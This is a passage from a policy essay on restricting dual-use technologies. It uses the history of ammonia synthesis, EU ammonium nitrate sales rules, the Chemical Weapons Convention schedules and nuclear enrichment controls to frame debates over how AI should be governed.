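Haber's Nobel lecture, in June 1920, is the best-known statement of the food case by someone involved. Haber said that practical use had not been the original aim of his experiments, but that he would hardly have worked so hard on them without believing in the economic need. He expected demand for reactive nitrogen to grow from a few hundred thousand tons a year to millions, and he ended by describing the farmer turning stones into bread. By then he had negotiated BASF's wartime contract for the German state and run the state's gas warfare programme, so he had good reason to emphasize food. The lecture is weak evidence of what motivated governments during the war.

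Their own decisions are better evidence. According to BASF, Bosch promised the army the raw material for munitions, a commitment that became known as the "Saltpeter Promise". Leuna was a war project from the start. Bosch lobbied for state money to build it, and the site was attractive partly because it was far from the French aircraft that had first bombed Oppau in May 1915. Leuna's planned capacity rose from 36,000 tons a year to 160,000 as the army asked for more shells. Travis concludes that the war secured the future of the Haber-Bosch process.

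The German state paid for ammonia synthesis chiefly to get explosives, though officials also thought about farmers. Soon after the war began, the chemist Nikodem Caro negotiated with Emil Fischer for more electricity to make cyanamide, mainly for agriculture, but that was a different process from ammonia synthesis. The American money of 1916 was for both explosives and agriculture.

### Bargaining for Oppau and Leuna in 1919

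Before the peace talks, France called for the destruction of every German arms factory. Oppau and Leuna had supplied munitions for much of the war, and Oppau was on the west bank of the Rhine, under French occupation.

The German chemical industry first wanted Carl Duisberg of Bayer to represent it at the talks. Duisberg declined and left for Switzerland, and Bosch went instead. The German patent office, DPMA, describes Bosch's role there as economic adviser.

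The Treaty of Versailles gave the Allies the use of German patents, including those on ammonia. Gannon explains that French engineers still could not make ammonia by the German method without BASF's help, because the patents left out the *tours de main*, the practical tricks that made the process work. Staff at the two plants avoided revealing these tricks to visiting French missions. The Allies were also divided, and the inter-Allied commission in the Rhineland backed BASF's refusal to help.

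Bosch could therefore offer France something it could not simply take. One night in June 1919, someone saw him climbing over the wall of the park where the German delegation was staying. He was on his way to meet Louis Frossard, a chemist on the French side who served on the commission inspecting German chemical works. Frossard later introduced him to Patart, who in July took charge of the Service des poudres, the French state's powder and explosives service. On 11 November 1919, a year to the day after the armistice, Patart and Bosch signed an agreement:

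- The German plants stayed open.
- BASF disclosed how to run the ammonia process and promised engineers to help build plants in France.
- France paid five million francs, plus a royalty on each kilogram of nitrogen for fifteen years, starting when its first plant reached 30 tons a day.

Food did play a part. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process* reports that Bosch defended the plants by saying the threat of famine knew no bounds. That was a serious argument in a country that had been hungry since 1916, although Bosch had the most to gain from it.

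The food benefit probably did not decide the matter. The Allies kept up their blockade of Germany until July 1919 and began to let food through only in March of that year. If fear of famine had been enough to save the ammonia plants, Bosch would not have had to hand over the process. In return for sparing them, France asked for the ability to make ammonia itself, and the official who signed for France was in charge of explosives.

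France also wanted fertilizer. Gannon describes self-sufficiency in fertilizer as the urgent need and explosives as a precaution against another war. When Patart defended the agreement in the French Senate in 1924, he pointed out how easily the German process could turn ammonia into urea for farmers. But wanting to feed France from French factories was a reason to acquire the process, which is different from being reluctant to take food away from the world. France would have had just as strong a reason to acquire it if Oppau had closed as soon as the engineers left.

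Reparations gave the Allies another reason to keep the plants running. The treaty entitled them to a quarter of Germany's current output of dyes and nitrogen, and a closed factory delivers nothing. (The Reparation Commission ended up claiming only 7% on average between 1920 and 1925.)

In September 1921 a store of fertilizer at Oppau exploded and killed 599 people, by heise online's count, in what is generally considered Germany's largest industrial accident. BASF rebuilt the plant within months.

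### The prohibition of 1946

After the Second World War the Allies went further and drew up a ban on ammonia synthesis. At Potsdam in 1945 they had agreed to eliminate Germany's war potential and to give priority to its farming and peaceful industries. The Allied Control Council, through which the four occupying powers governed the country, turned that agreement into a detailed plan in March 1946.

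The plan lists synthetic ammonia among the products for which Germany was to lose all its manufacturing equipment, along with synthetic fuel, synthetic rubber and ball bearings. But it lets the ammonia plants run until Germany could import enough nitrogen and pay for it, and limits them in the meantime to the country's peacetime needs. Its stated reason is that farmers needed fertilizer. The plan's summary table puts ammonia under prohibited industries but in its own category, apart from aircraft, magnesium and other things that Germany had to stop making outright. Later summaries of the plan often list ammonia simply as a prohibited industry.

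People understood the arrangement at the time. In *German Post-war Trade Economy*, a newspaper report of 30 March 1946, a British officer explained that Germany would temporarily keep some of the prohibited industries to meet needs at home.

The need for food thus determined when the prohibition would take effect and how much the plants could make until then, but four governments still agreed to the prohibition. Their reasoning is close to the comparison of total and marginal benefit. German fields needed nitrogen, but it did not have to come from German factories, so closing the factories would reduce the food supply only a little once imports could replace their output. The planners did care about hunger. A 1945 U.S. State Department paper accepted that Germany might stop making synthetic oil and rubber, but said that it would have to keep up farm production as far as possible.

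Money mattered as well as hunger, because the occupying powers were paying for much of what Germany could not afford. In August 1947 the United States and Britain revised the plan for their own zones, which did not include Oppau or Leuna. *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947), available from GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, estimates that importing food, seed and fertilizer for a basic diet would cost 1 to 1.25 billion dollars a year, at least half of everything the zones needed from abroad. Shutting an ammonia plant would have added to that cost.

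The revised plan allowed Germany much more steel, machinery and chemicals, but it left the arrangement for ammonia unchanged. It also called for removing or destroying 40% to 50% of the two zones' chemical capacity, counting wartime explosives works, which made up more than three-quarters of the losses. The Allies therefore demolished explosives factories but let Germany keep making ammonia, which is used for both fertilizer and explosives.

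The Allies never carried out the prohibition on ammonia. In 1951 the three Western powers removed all limits on its production in West Germany. By then they were discussing what West Germany should contribute to their defence against the Soviet Union, and they had much less interest in keeping West German industry weak.

The 1946 plan shows that governments could contemplate restricting ammonia, but it applied only to one defeated country of about 66 million people. The victors kept their own plants, and imported ammonia was supposed to replace what Germany lost. Nobody at the Control Council was considering restricting the whole world's supply, which would have put much more food at stake.

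### Why no government restricted its own plants

Both episodes concerned an enemy's factories, so they don't explain why governments did not restrict ammonia at home or agree with each other to limit it. Food is only one of several possible reasons.

The best-supported reason ammonia stayed unrestricted is that each power wanted its own source of explosives. France learned during the First World War why it needed one. Its 1914 mobilization plan provided for 24 tons of gunpowder a day and no new high explosives, because the generals expected a short war and thought existing stocks would last. By July 1917 the programme called for 610 tons of powder and 940 tons of nitrogen-based explosives a day, and France had to import the nitrogen by sea.

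Patart concluded in his 1922 lecture that a country that could not count on controlling the seas could use the Haber-Bosch process to supply its farms in peacetime and its army in war without depending on foreigners. The government also wanted any French plant using the German process to be as far as possible from the German border, and two companies left the project because of this. France eventually built the plant at Toulouse, in the far south-west. Distance from the border has little benefit if a plant makes only fertilizer.

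This explanation fits how governments treated German plants as well as their own. In 1919 France agreed to leave Oppau open in exchange for an ammonia industry of its own, and in 1946 the victors planned to abolish Germany's industry while keeping theirs. But an ammonia plant serves the army and the farm equally well, so the decision to build one rarely shows how much each counted. Governments did not always separate the two purposes either. The Conversation's *Fertiliser* (2026) argues that fertilizer helped shape military strategy in the first half of the twentieth century, and both world wars had shown that a hungry country fights badly.

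The spread of knowledge also made restriction harder, though mostly after 1919. That year, only the German process could work on an industrial scale. But the Italian chemist Luigi Casale already had a small unit making 100 kilograms of ammonia a day, and the French inventor Georges Claude had a method that used more than four times the pressure of the German process. The United States published nearly everything its missions had learned inside the German factories. By 1922 Patart could name ammonia plants in England, Italy and New York State, and he expected German patents on high-pressure synthesis to expire within two years.

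However, knowledge spread more slowly than this suggests. France had the patents, BASF's instructions and plenty of chemists, but quarrels between supporters of the German process and those of Claude's helped to delay production. The Toulouse plant made its first ammonia in 1927, eight years after the treaty. A restriction imposed in 1919 might have held for several years, so the spread of knowledge better explains why ammonia went unrestricted in the 1930s than why it did at Versailles.

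A third possibility is that governments saw no point in restricting one source of nitrogen when Chilean nitrate, cyanamide and the electric arc were also available. Travis cites a 1920 estimate that Germany could produce 500,000 tons of nitrogen a year in peacetime, 40% of it from cyanamide and gas works.

These alternatives would have made a ban on the Haber-Bosch process less effective against explosives. They would also have reduced the loss of food from a ban, so they weaken both the case for a ban and the food objection to it. In Gannon's account of the negotiations, nobody on either side argues that closing the plants would be futile. The alternatives mattered less to a country under blockade, which is the situation the French planners feared.

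The weakest explanation is that no organization existed to restrict ammonia. The Allies had inspectors in German chemical works in 1919, and one of them, Frossard, carried messages for the deal that kept the plants open. In separate talks over reparations, the German companies got technical inspection of their factories lifted, leaving little more than a check on prices. In 1946 the Control Council had almost unlimited authority over Germany. No organization had power over the victors, but the first explanation accounts for that, because countries that wanted their own munitions supply had no reason to create one.

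Governments had also been warned about the problem. In *The Riddle of the Rhine*, Lefebure (1923) called organic chemical factories "arsenals in disguise" and pointed out that a government could quickly and quietly convert a dye works to make weapons. He was writing about poison gas, but after Oppau the same was obviously true of ammonia plants.

Food was one reason among several, and before 1950 the governments that considered it were mostly concerned about their own harvests or the cost of feeding a country they occupied. Wanting an independent supply of munitions explains more of the decisions, especially the French one. It also explains why governments could value ammonia highly and still try to take it away from an enemy.

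### When a benefit can explain a decision

A benefit can influence a decision only if the people deciding know about it or expect it. Fertilizer fed 2.6 billion people in 2000, but that benefit did not influence the talks of 1919. At that time the process could have fed about six million people, and the most famous forecast implied a small fraction of today's nitrogen use. When someone claims that governments left a technology unrestricted because of its benefits, an assessor should ask how large those benefits were, or seemed likely to become, when the decision was made.

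The later food benefit does explain why nobody can now reverse the earlier choice to leave ammonia unrestricted. As farmers came to rely on synthetic nitrogen, countries planted crops bred to use it and their populations grew. When Sri Lanka's government tried to give it up within weeks in 2021, harvests fell. Ammonia escaped restriction before it fed billions of people, but once they depended on it, a general ban would have been a catastrophe.

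This gives some support to controlling a dual-use technology early, while few people depend on it, but it also gives a reason for caution. If the Allies had somehow ended ammonia synthesis for good in 1919, they would have estimated the loss as food for six million people, when the real loss would have been hundreds of times larger. Closing only the two German plants would have done far less harm, because Casale, Claude and others would probably have supplied working processes within a few years. An early restriction is therefore much safer if it expires unless renewed, since the people who impose it are likely to misjudge the size of the technology's benefit.

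## Choosing what to control: the process, the product, the buyer or the use

In 1946 the Allies planned to close Germany's ammonia plants to keep the country from rearming. Today, governments worried about explosives usually let ammonia plants operate and impose controls later in the supply chain, such as limits on who may buy ammonium nitrate. A simple choice between restricting a dual-use technology and leaving it unrestricted overlooks these options, which differ greatly in how much they burden civilians.

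A restriction can act at four points of control:

| Point of control | What it could mean for nitrogen | Cost to farmers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Closing or rationing ammonia plants | Up to most of their fertilizer | An attacker may have another source of nitrogen |
| Product | Allowing only weaker or harder-to-detonate ammonium nitrate | More weight to haul, or a switch to another fertilizer | Other ingredients for explosives remain on sale |
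| Buyer | Selling only to people with a professional need | Proof of identity and a form | Buyers can lie |
| Use | Outlawing bomb-making and punishing it | None | Police may learn of the crime too late |

Controls further down the table generally cost farmers less, but they also leave less time to stop an attack. The right point of control also depends on the attacker, since checks on buyers don't stop an army that owns its factories.

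Restricting the product can burden farmers more than it seems to. A farmer who spreads 150 kilograms of nitrogen on each of 50 hectares needs 7.5 tons of nitrogen. That takes 21 tons of pure ammonium nitrate, which is 35% nitrogen, or 47 tons of a version diluted to 16%. If a government allowed only the diluted version, most farmers would probably switch to urea and haul 16 tons.

Testing the product is less restrictive, because farmers can still buy it at full strength. European rules require makers of ammonium nitrate fertilizer with a high nitrogen content to test its resistance to detonation, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), a notice on changes to fertilizer law.

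### Limiting sales of ammonium nitrate

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) combines limits on the product with checks on the buyer. It covers explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can turn into homemade explosives, and has applied since February 2021. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use ammonium nitrate with more than 16% nitrogen, meaning a mixture that is more than 45.7% ammonium nitrate. Governments may license members of the public to buy somewhat stronger versions of a few other chemicals, including nitric acid, but not of ammonium nitrate.

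Farmers can still buy the concentrated product because the ban does not apply to professional users. A part-time farmer with a small plot counts as one. The seller has to ask for:

- proof of identity
- the buyer's trade, company name, address and tax or registration number
- what the buyer will use the product for

A seller who has checked a customer within the past year doesn't have to check again unless the new order is very different from earlier ones. The seller has to judge whether the stated use fits the buyer's trade, keep the information for 18 months and report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Farmers also have to report significant thefts within 24 hours.

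The regulation does not limit how much ammonia a company may make, and neither of its two lists of chemicals includes urea. It also protects trade by barring member states, with some exceptions, from using the threat of homemade explosives as a reason to add their own restrictions.

The paperwork probably costs a farmer very little. If it takes half an hour a year and the farmer's time is worth €20 an hour, it costs €10 a year. The 21 tons of ammonium nitrate in the earlier example cost about €12,000 at the average EU price in 2016 (about €560 a ton), so the paperwork adds less than 0.1%.

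Indirect costs could be larger. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) reviewed an earlier version of the rules, in effect from 2014, and found that shops bore the heaviest burden, mainly from training staff and reporting suspicious sales. Some shops stopped selling restricted chemicals that they could still have sold to licence holders. If a rural supplier did the same with ammonium nitrate, nearby farmers would have to travel further or change fertilizers.

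Hobby gardeners lose access altogether, but they were never a large part of the market. The Commission estimated that the public accounted for 1.5% of sales of explosives precursors in 2010, before the restrictions. EU producers sold about €1.13 billion of ammonium nitrate in 2016. If the public's share of that was also 1.5%, a ban would affect sales of about €17 million a year. Gardeners would lose much less than this because they can buy other fertilizers.

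National authorities estimate that one recent attack with homemade explosives cost more than €100 million. Preventing one such attack every six years would offset the full €17 million a year, but not the cost of the checks.

It is much harder to say whether the rules prevent that many attacks. The Commission reported that restricted chemicals became harder to find in shops after 2014, and that in one country police cases involving them fell by a third. In 2015 a German shop reported a suspicious purchase, which helped police stop an attack on a bicycle race in Frankfurt. But terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris that year, in Brussels in 2016 and in Manchester in 2017. Some attackers had bought restricted chemicals in ordinary shops by pretending to be professionals.

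These attacks provide little evidence about the ammonium nitrate rule in particular, because most recent ones used TATP, an explosive that does not contain ammonium nitrate. An older EU chemicals law already limited sales of concentrated ammonium nitrate to farmers and other professionals, so the 2019 regulation should get credit only for what it added, mainly the checks on buyers and the ban on possession.

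A European Commission report on the regulation quotes a finding by Europol, the EU's police agency, that people made more homemade explosives from precursors, including ammonium nitrate, in 2021. But 2021 was the regulation's first year, and people could legally keep what they had already bought until February 2022. The Commission announced in July 2024 that it would revise the rules, and it consulted the public from March to June 2025, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU law. The rule is cheap, but nobody yet knows how many attacks it has prevented.

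In 2018 the Commission considered a stricter, more expensive version that would have banned all sales of restricted precursors to the public, added more chemicals to the list and required details of every professional purchase to go to the authorities in real time. It expected these and related measures to raise companies' costs by 10% to 30% overall, and rejected them as disproportionate.

### Banning a purpose instead of a chemical

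Concentration limits don't work for a chemical that industry needs at full strength. Phosgene killed more soldiers than any other gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make polyurethane foam, hard plastics, medicines and pesticides. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries, allows manufacturers to keep making phosgene.

The convention does this through a rule called the general-purpose criterion. As The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains, it forbids purposes, not chemicals as such. Every use of a toxic chemical is illegal unless it serves one of four purposes:

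- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that don't depend on the chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

The type and quantity also have to fit the purpose. A tank of phosgene is legal at a plastics factory, but the same phosgene in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon. Unlike a list, the criterion covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

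The weakness of a rule based on purpose is that inspectors can see chemicals, equipment and records, but not what they are intended for. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to guide inspections. According to a copy of the treaty's annex published by the Federation of American Scientists, these lists do not define chemical weapons, so a chemical that is on none of them can still be one.

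| Schedule | Example | Civilian market | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Little or none | A country may hold at most one ton in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Modest | Plants above set thresholds file declarations and admit inspectors, and members may not trade with non-members |
| 3 | Phosgene | Large | Plants making over 30 tons a year file declarations, and those making over 200 tons may face inspection |

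The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, gives the tests for Schedule 1 in its *Annex on Chemicals* (2019). They include whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon. According to a guide on the World Trade Organization (WTO) website, the treaty restricts trade in these chemicals so strictly because they have little or no permitted use.

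Phosgene would easily qualify as a weapon, but it is on Schedule 3 because of its civilian market. One of the Schedule 3 criteria in the OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) is that companies may produce the chemical in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes. The governments that wrote the convention gave phosgene lighter controls than sarin but kept it on the list, whereas the benefit argument implies leaving such a useful chemical unrestricted.

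For a company, these controls mean forms and occasional visits. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, governments report each year's activity within 90 days of the year's end and send forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the new year starts. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records the status of these declarations on 31 March, when the 90 days ended.

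The OPCW planned 200 inspections of civilian sites a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic, so inspectors visit only a small part of the world's chemical industry in any year. Someone buying one of the industry's products, such as a foam mattress, would hardly notice the cost of these inspections. The preamble to the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, lists promoting free trade in chemicals for permitted purposes among the treaty's aims.

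By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tons. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. International investigators concluded that in April 2018 a Syrian helicopter dropped cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma, killing 43 people. The schedules don't list chlorine because cities everywhere use it to clean drinking water. The general-purpose criterion made the attack illegal, and investigators could establish who was responsible, but factory inspections would not have prevented it.

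### Sharing nuclear power but withholding enrichment

Inspecting factories and outlawing misuse is a reasonable approach to phosgene because diverting some of it would not give a government the power to destroy a city. Diverting enriched uranium could, so governments control part of the technology behind nuclear reactors more tightly than any phosgene factory, even though reactors produce about 9% of the world's electricity with very little carbon dioxide.

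About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons usually use about 90%.

These percentages make reactor fuel look much further from a bomb than it is. Most of the enrichment work comes early, when there is the most of the other uranium to remove. By the time uranium reaches 4%, the plant has done about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, and the same kind of centrifuge can do the rest. Reprocessing poses a similar problem because it separates plutonium from used fuel, and a country can put that plutonium into new fuel or a weapon. In both cases, civilian and military uses depend on the same difficult step, as they do with ammonia synthesis.

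The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

The treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing. Inspectors use measurements, seals and cameras to check that no material goes missing from existing plants. Governments that have the technology also try not to spread it. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to be especially cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment.

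A country can have nuclear power without an enrichment plant. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing. It now gets about a quarter of its electricity from four reactors that run on imported fuel. The total benefit of enrichment is large, since most of the world's reactors could not run without it, but the marginal benefit of one more country having its own plant is usually small.

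A country that imports reactor fuel risks losing its supply. Russia has roughly 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, many Western electricity companies had to look for other sources. South Korea has run its reactors on imported enriched uranium for decades, but has also pressed the United States for permission to enrich its own. To reduce the risk, the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019 for countries whose supply fails for political reasons.

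Governments disagree about whether these restrictions are compatible with Article IV. Iran has long argued that the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment, while the United States has generally replied that the treaty creates no specific right to enrich. The treaty mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing, so each side can claim to be following it. Many countries without nuclear weapons also find it unfair that governments with enrichment plants tell others not to build them. That objection has some force, since the restriction protects everyone but only some countries give anything up.

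It is also hard to measure how much these controls have achieved. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But his fear is weak evidence of what would have happened without the controls. Many countries may have gone without nuclear weapons because an ally promised to defend them, or because the weapons cost too much.

The failures are easier to identify. Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, built centrifuges from designs that one of its scientists had taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. By June 2025, inspectors estimated that Iran had over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Governments had plenty of warning but could not agree on how to respond, and that month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

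### Six questions to ask about a restriction

People already use these regimes as models for other technologies. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite both treaties in support of limiting the computing power that companies can use to train AI. Whether such a comparison holds depends on the features that made control worthwhile in the original case. Six questions bring them out:

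1. Does the benefit depend on the thing restricted? Farmers depend on ammonia synthesis, but hardly at all on anonymous sales of ammonium nitrate.
2. Are there substitutes? Before an EU country's authorities license someone to buy an explosives precursor, they have to consider whether a weaker version or another chemical would do.
3. Can someone block the harm further downstream? If so, a restriction there will usually cost civilians less.
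4. Is the worst harm recoverable? If survivors cannot rebuild and correct the rules afterwards, there is a case for a wider margin of safety.
5. Would harm show itself in time to act? If it would, governments can wait for evidence before tightening the rules.
6. Would the restriction work, given how far the technology has spread? It does little if attackers can turn to another supplier.

How much benefit a restriction removes depends on how much people rely on the technology and what substitutes they have. How widely the technology has spread limits how much harm the restriction can prevent. The other three questions help decide where to act, how soon, and how much error to allow for.

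The table applies the questions to three restrictions: closing ammonia plants, banning the manufacture of scheduled chemicals with large civilian markets, and refusing enrichment plants to countries that don't have them. "For" means the answer supports the restriction, and "against" means it doesn't.

| Question | Closing ammonia plants | Banning chemicals such as phosgene | Refusing new countries enrichment |
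|---|---|---|---|
| Does the benefit depend on it? | Against: about half of the protein people eat does | Against: makers of foam and plastics need phosgene | For: reactors can run on imported fuel |
| Are there substitutes? | Against: legumes and manure could replace only part of it, and slowly | Mixed: some plastics have phosgene-free methods, but many products don't | For: several countries sell enriched uranium |
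| Can someone block the harm downstream? | Mixed: shops can check buyers, but armies own their factories | Against: inspectors can look for diversion and weapons production | For: a bomb workshop is small and easy to hide |
| Is the worst harm recoverable? | Against: nearly all of it is | Against: gas attacks are terrible but limited | For: a large nuclear war might not be |
| Would harm show itself in time? | Against: pollution builds up slowly, and bombings come one at a time | Mixed: declarations help, but a secret stockpile could go unnoticed | For: without inspections, the first sign might be a nuclear test |
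| Would the restriction work? | Against: dozens of countries have plants | Against: the chemistry is old and widely known | Mixed: few countries can enrich, but some have evaded the controls |

Some of these scores are debatable. Anyone who thinks inspectors would nearly always catch a country making weapons-grade uranium could change the third and fifth answers on enrichment to "mixed". That would weaken the case for refusing new plants, though the small loss of benefit would still support it.

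Counting the answers as votes would be a mistake. A restriction that cannot work is not worth having, even if the other five answers support it. A chance of irrecoverable harm can also outweigh several opposing answers, provided someone can plausibly explain how the harm would happen.

The results roughly match what governments do, which is to leave ammonia synthesis unrestricted, let companies make phosgene under inspection, and try to keep enrichment from spreading. The questions come from these same cases, so the match is not independent evidence for them. A better test would be to apply them to a restriction that the table leaves out and see whether the answers are sensible.

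Sarin is on the schedules alongside phosgene, but it has almost no civilian use, so the first two answers change from "against" and "mixed" to "for". The convention bans it almost completely. The case for limiting public sales of ammonium nitrate is also much stronger than the case for closing ammonia plants, because little food depends on those sales and gardeners have other fertilizers. The worst harm is just as recoverable as before, but a restriction that sacrifices so little needs to prevent only a few attacks to be worthwhile. The case is weakest on the last question, because a determined buyer can pose as a farmer.

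The answers can also change with time. A ban on ammonia synthesis in 1919 might have worked for several years, but one would be unlikely to work today. Uranium enrichment has spread far more slowly, partly because governments have withheld the equipment, but each country that learns to build its own centrifuges makes further refusals less effective.

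## Measuring AI's benefits the same way

Judging a restriction on AI requires knowing how much AI benefits people and how much of that benefit the restriction would remove. A century of harvests helps show how much fertilizer benefits people. Most of AI's expected benefit is still in the future, and people who oppose restricting AI seldom try to estimate it.

### How people make the argument for AI

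Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, came close to the pure benefit argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). The manifesto says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls those deaths a form of murder, but it does not estimate how many there would be.

More careful defenders usually make a different argument. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) likens AI to industrialization. He wrote it after the US Department of War declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop its limits on their use in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. One commentator had compared AI to nuclear weapons, which no government would leave under a private company's control. Patel replies that a bomb does one thing, while AI will have thousands of uses across the economy. The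 Industrial Revolution also led to chemical weapons and aerial bombing, and free societies responded by restricting those weapons without taking control of every factory. Patel would treat AI the same way, banning specific destructive uses such as cyberattacks and limiting what governments may do with it.

Patel can defend his views on regulating AI without counting its benefits. He mainly fears that officials would abuse any broad power over AI, because they could stretch a term like "catastrophic risk" to cover whatever they disliked. He accepts that some regulation may be inevitable and could help companies coordinate on safety, but admits that he doesn't know how to design it to prevent abuse. His one large exception is that he would no longer accept private control if a single company gained such a lead that it could take over the world.

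The comparison with industrialization supports more regulation than Patel concludes it does. Ammonia plants were part of industrialization, and governments today try to prevent harm as well as punish bombers. They inspect phosgene plants, try to keep centrifuges from spreading, and make sellers check who buys ammonium nitrate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar policy by a different argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they want most defences against misuse to be downstream of the model. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to steal someone's password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud.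 If developers train it to refuse, they either block honest users or fail to stop determined criminals, so email filters and browser protections work better. This argument about separability applies equally well to ammonia.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits that society gives up by restricting AI. They mean this as a warning against cost-benefit analysis of AI policy, in which the probabilities of catastrophe are guesses too. But it also weakens the benefit argument, because nobody can show that a restriction takes away too much without knowing how much it takes away. Their own objection to restrictions is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people reject. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they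 add that restricting the makers of dual-use tools can cut the public off from useful products in order to stop a few bad actors, but they don't estimate how much the public would lose.

The case for regulating uses instead of models goes back at least to 2023, when the head of OpenAI and others were proposing licences for the most powerful models. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argued that the only way to guarantee that nobody misuses a model would be to keep the public from using it directly, which would leave a few companies and governments with enormous power. In 2024 he argued much the same against a California bill on large models, which the governor later vetoed. Howard's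 argument applies best when the harm begins with a person choosing to misuse a model, and less well when AI agents do damage that nobody asked for, which was rarely a problem with the models of 2023.

### Which older technology to compare AI with

People who want international limits on AI often take nuclear non-proliferation as their model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons not to:

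- AI has far more uses. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the atom's main geopolitical use is the bomb.
- Nothing that goes into AI is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, because very few companies can make them, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers into China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own.
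- A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. (The essay allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might change this.)

Only the point about uses concerns the benefit. The others concern whether a restriction would work and how much a country gains by evading it, and they would apply equally to a technology with no civilian value.

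According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI lacks the sharp line between civil and military programmes that nuclear technology has. The United States seeks agreements with nearly 50 countries that receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium. Enrichment blurs the line, but those countries get the electricity without taking the most dangerous step. For AI, nobody has measured how much of the benefit people could get from models that lack the most dangerous abilities.

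RAND, an American research organization, leaves the choice of comparison open. It thinks how far older governance models apply depends on how AI develops, including whether it threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical equipment that governments can monitor.

Nuclear power also shows that fear can deprive people of a benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that accidents with ordinary AI products are better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. Countries did not race to build unsafe reactors, because an accident would mostly hurt the country that allowed it. But public backlash in many countries is generally thought to have severely held back nuclear power.

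Few writers on AI mention ammonia, though it is a much better example of an enormous benefit than uranium is. One exception, The Fiefdom of Files' *Air to Bread* (2025), compares AI safety research to synthetic fertilizer, and increasingly intelligent machines to the population that fertilizer allowed to keep growing. On that reading, ammonia is a reason to invest in safety, but the comparison doesn't address whether to leave AI unrestricted.

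Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) discusses the same industry but leaves out ammonia. It treats mustard gas as a reason for countries to agree not to spread dangerous AI, dynamite as a reason to make AI tools widely available so that defenders have them too, and leaded petrol as a reason to listen to people who warn of harm early. Chemists developed all three within about sixty years, so a government can't work out how to regulate AI by likening it to industrial chemistry.

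### Expecting great benefits and still wanting limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts the benefit argument's first premise but rejects its conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay can do. He still wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and believes that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

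In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because of the benefits. So he gives the benefits heavy weight as a reason not to halt, but much less as a reason not to slow down. That is the right weighting if a slower pace forfeits only a small part of them.

Amodei prefers to compare AI with cars, aeroplanes and medicines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he proposes that independent experts test the most powerful models and that the government be able to block unsafe ones, much as the US aviation regulator does with aircraft. People value cars, aeroplanes and medicines highly, but governments still don't let companies sell them untested.

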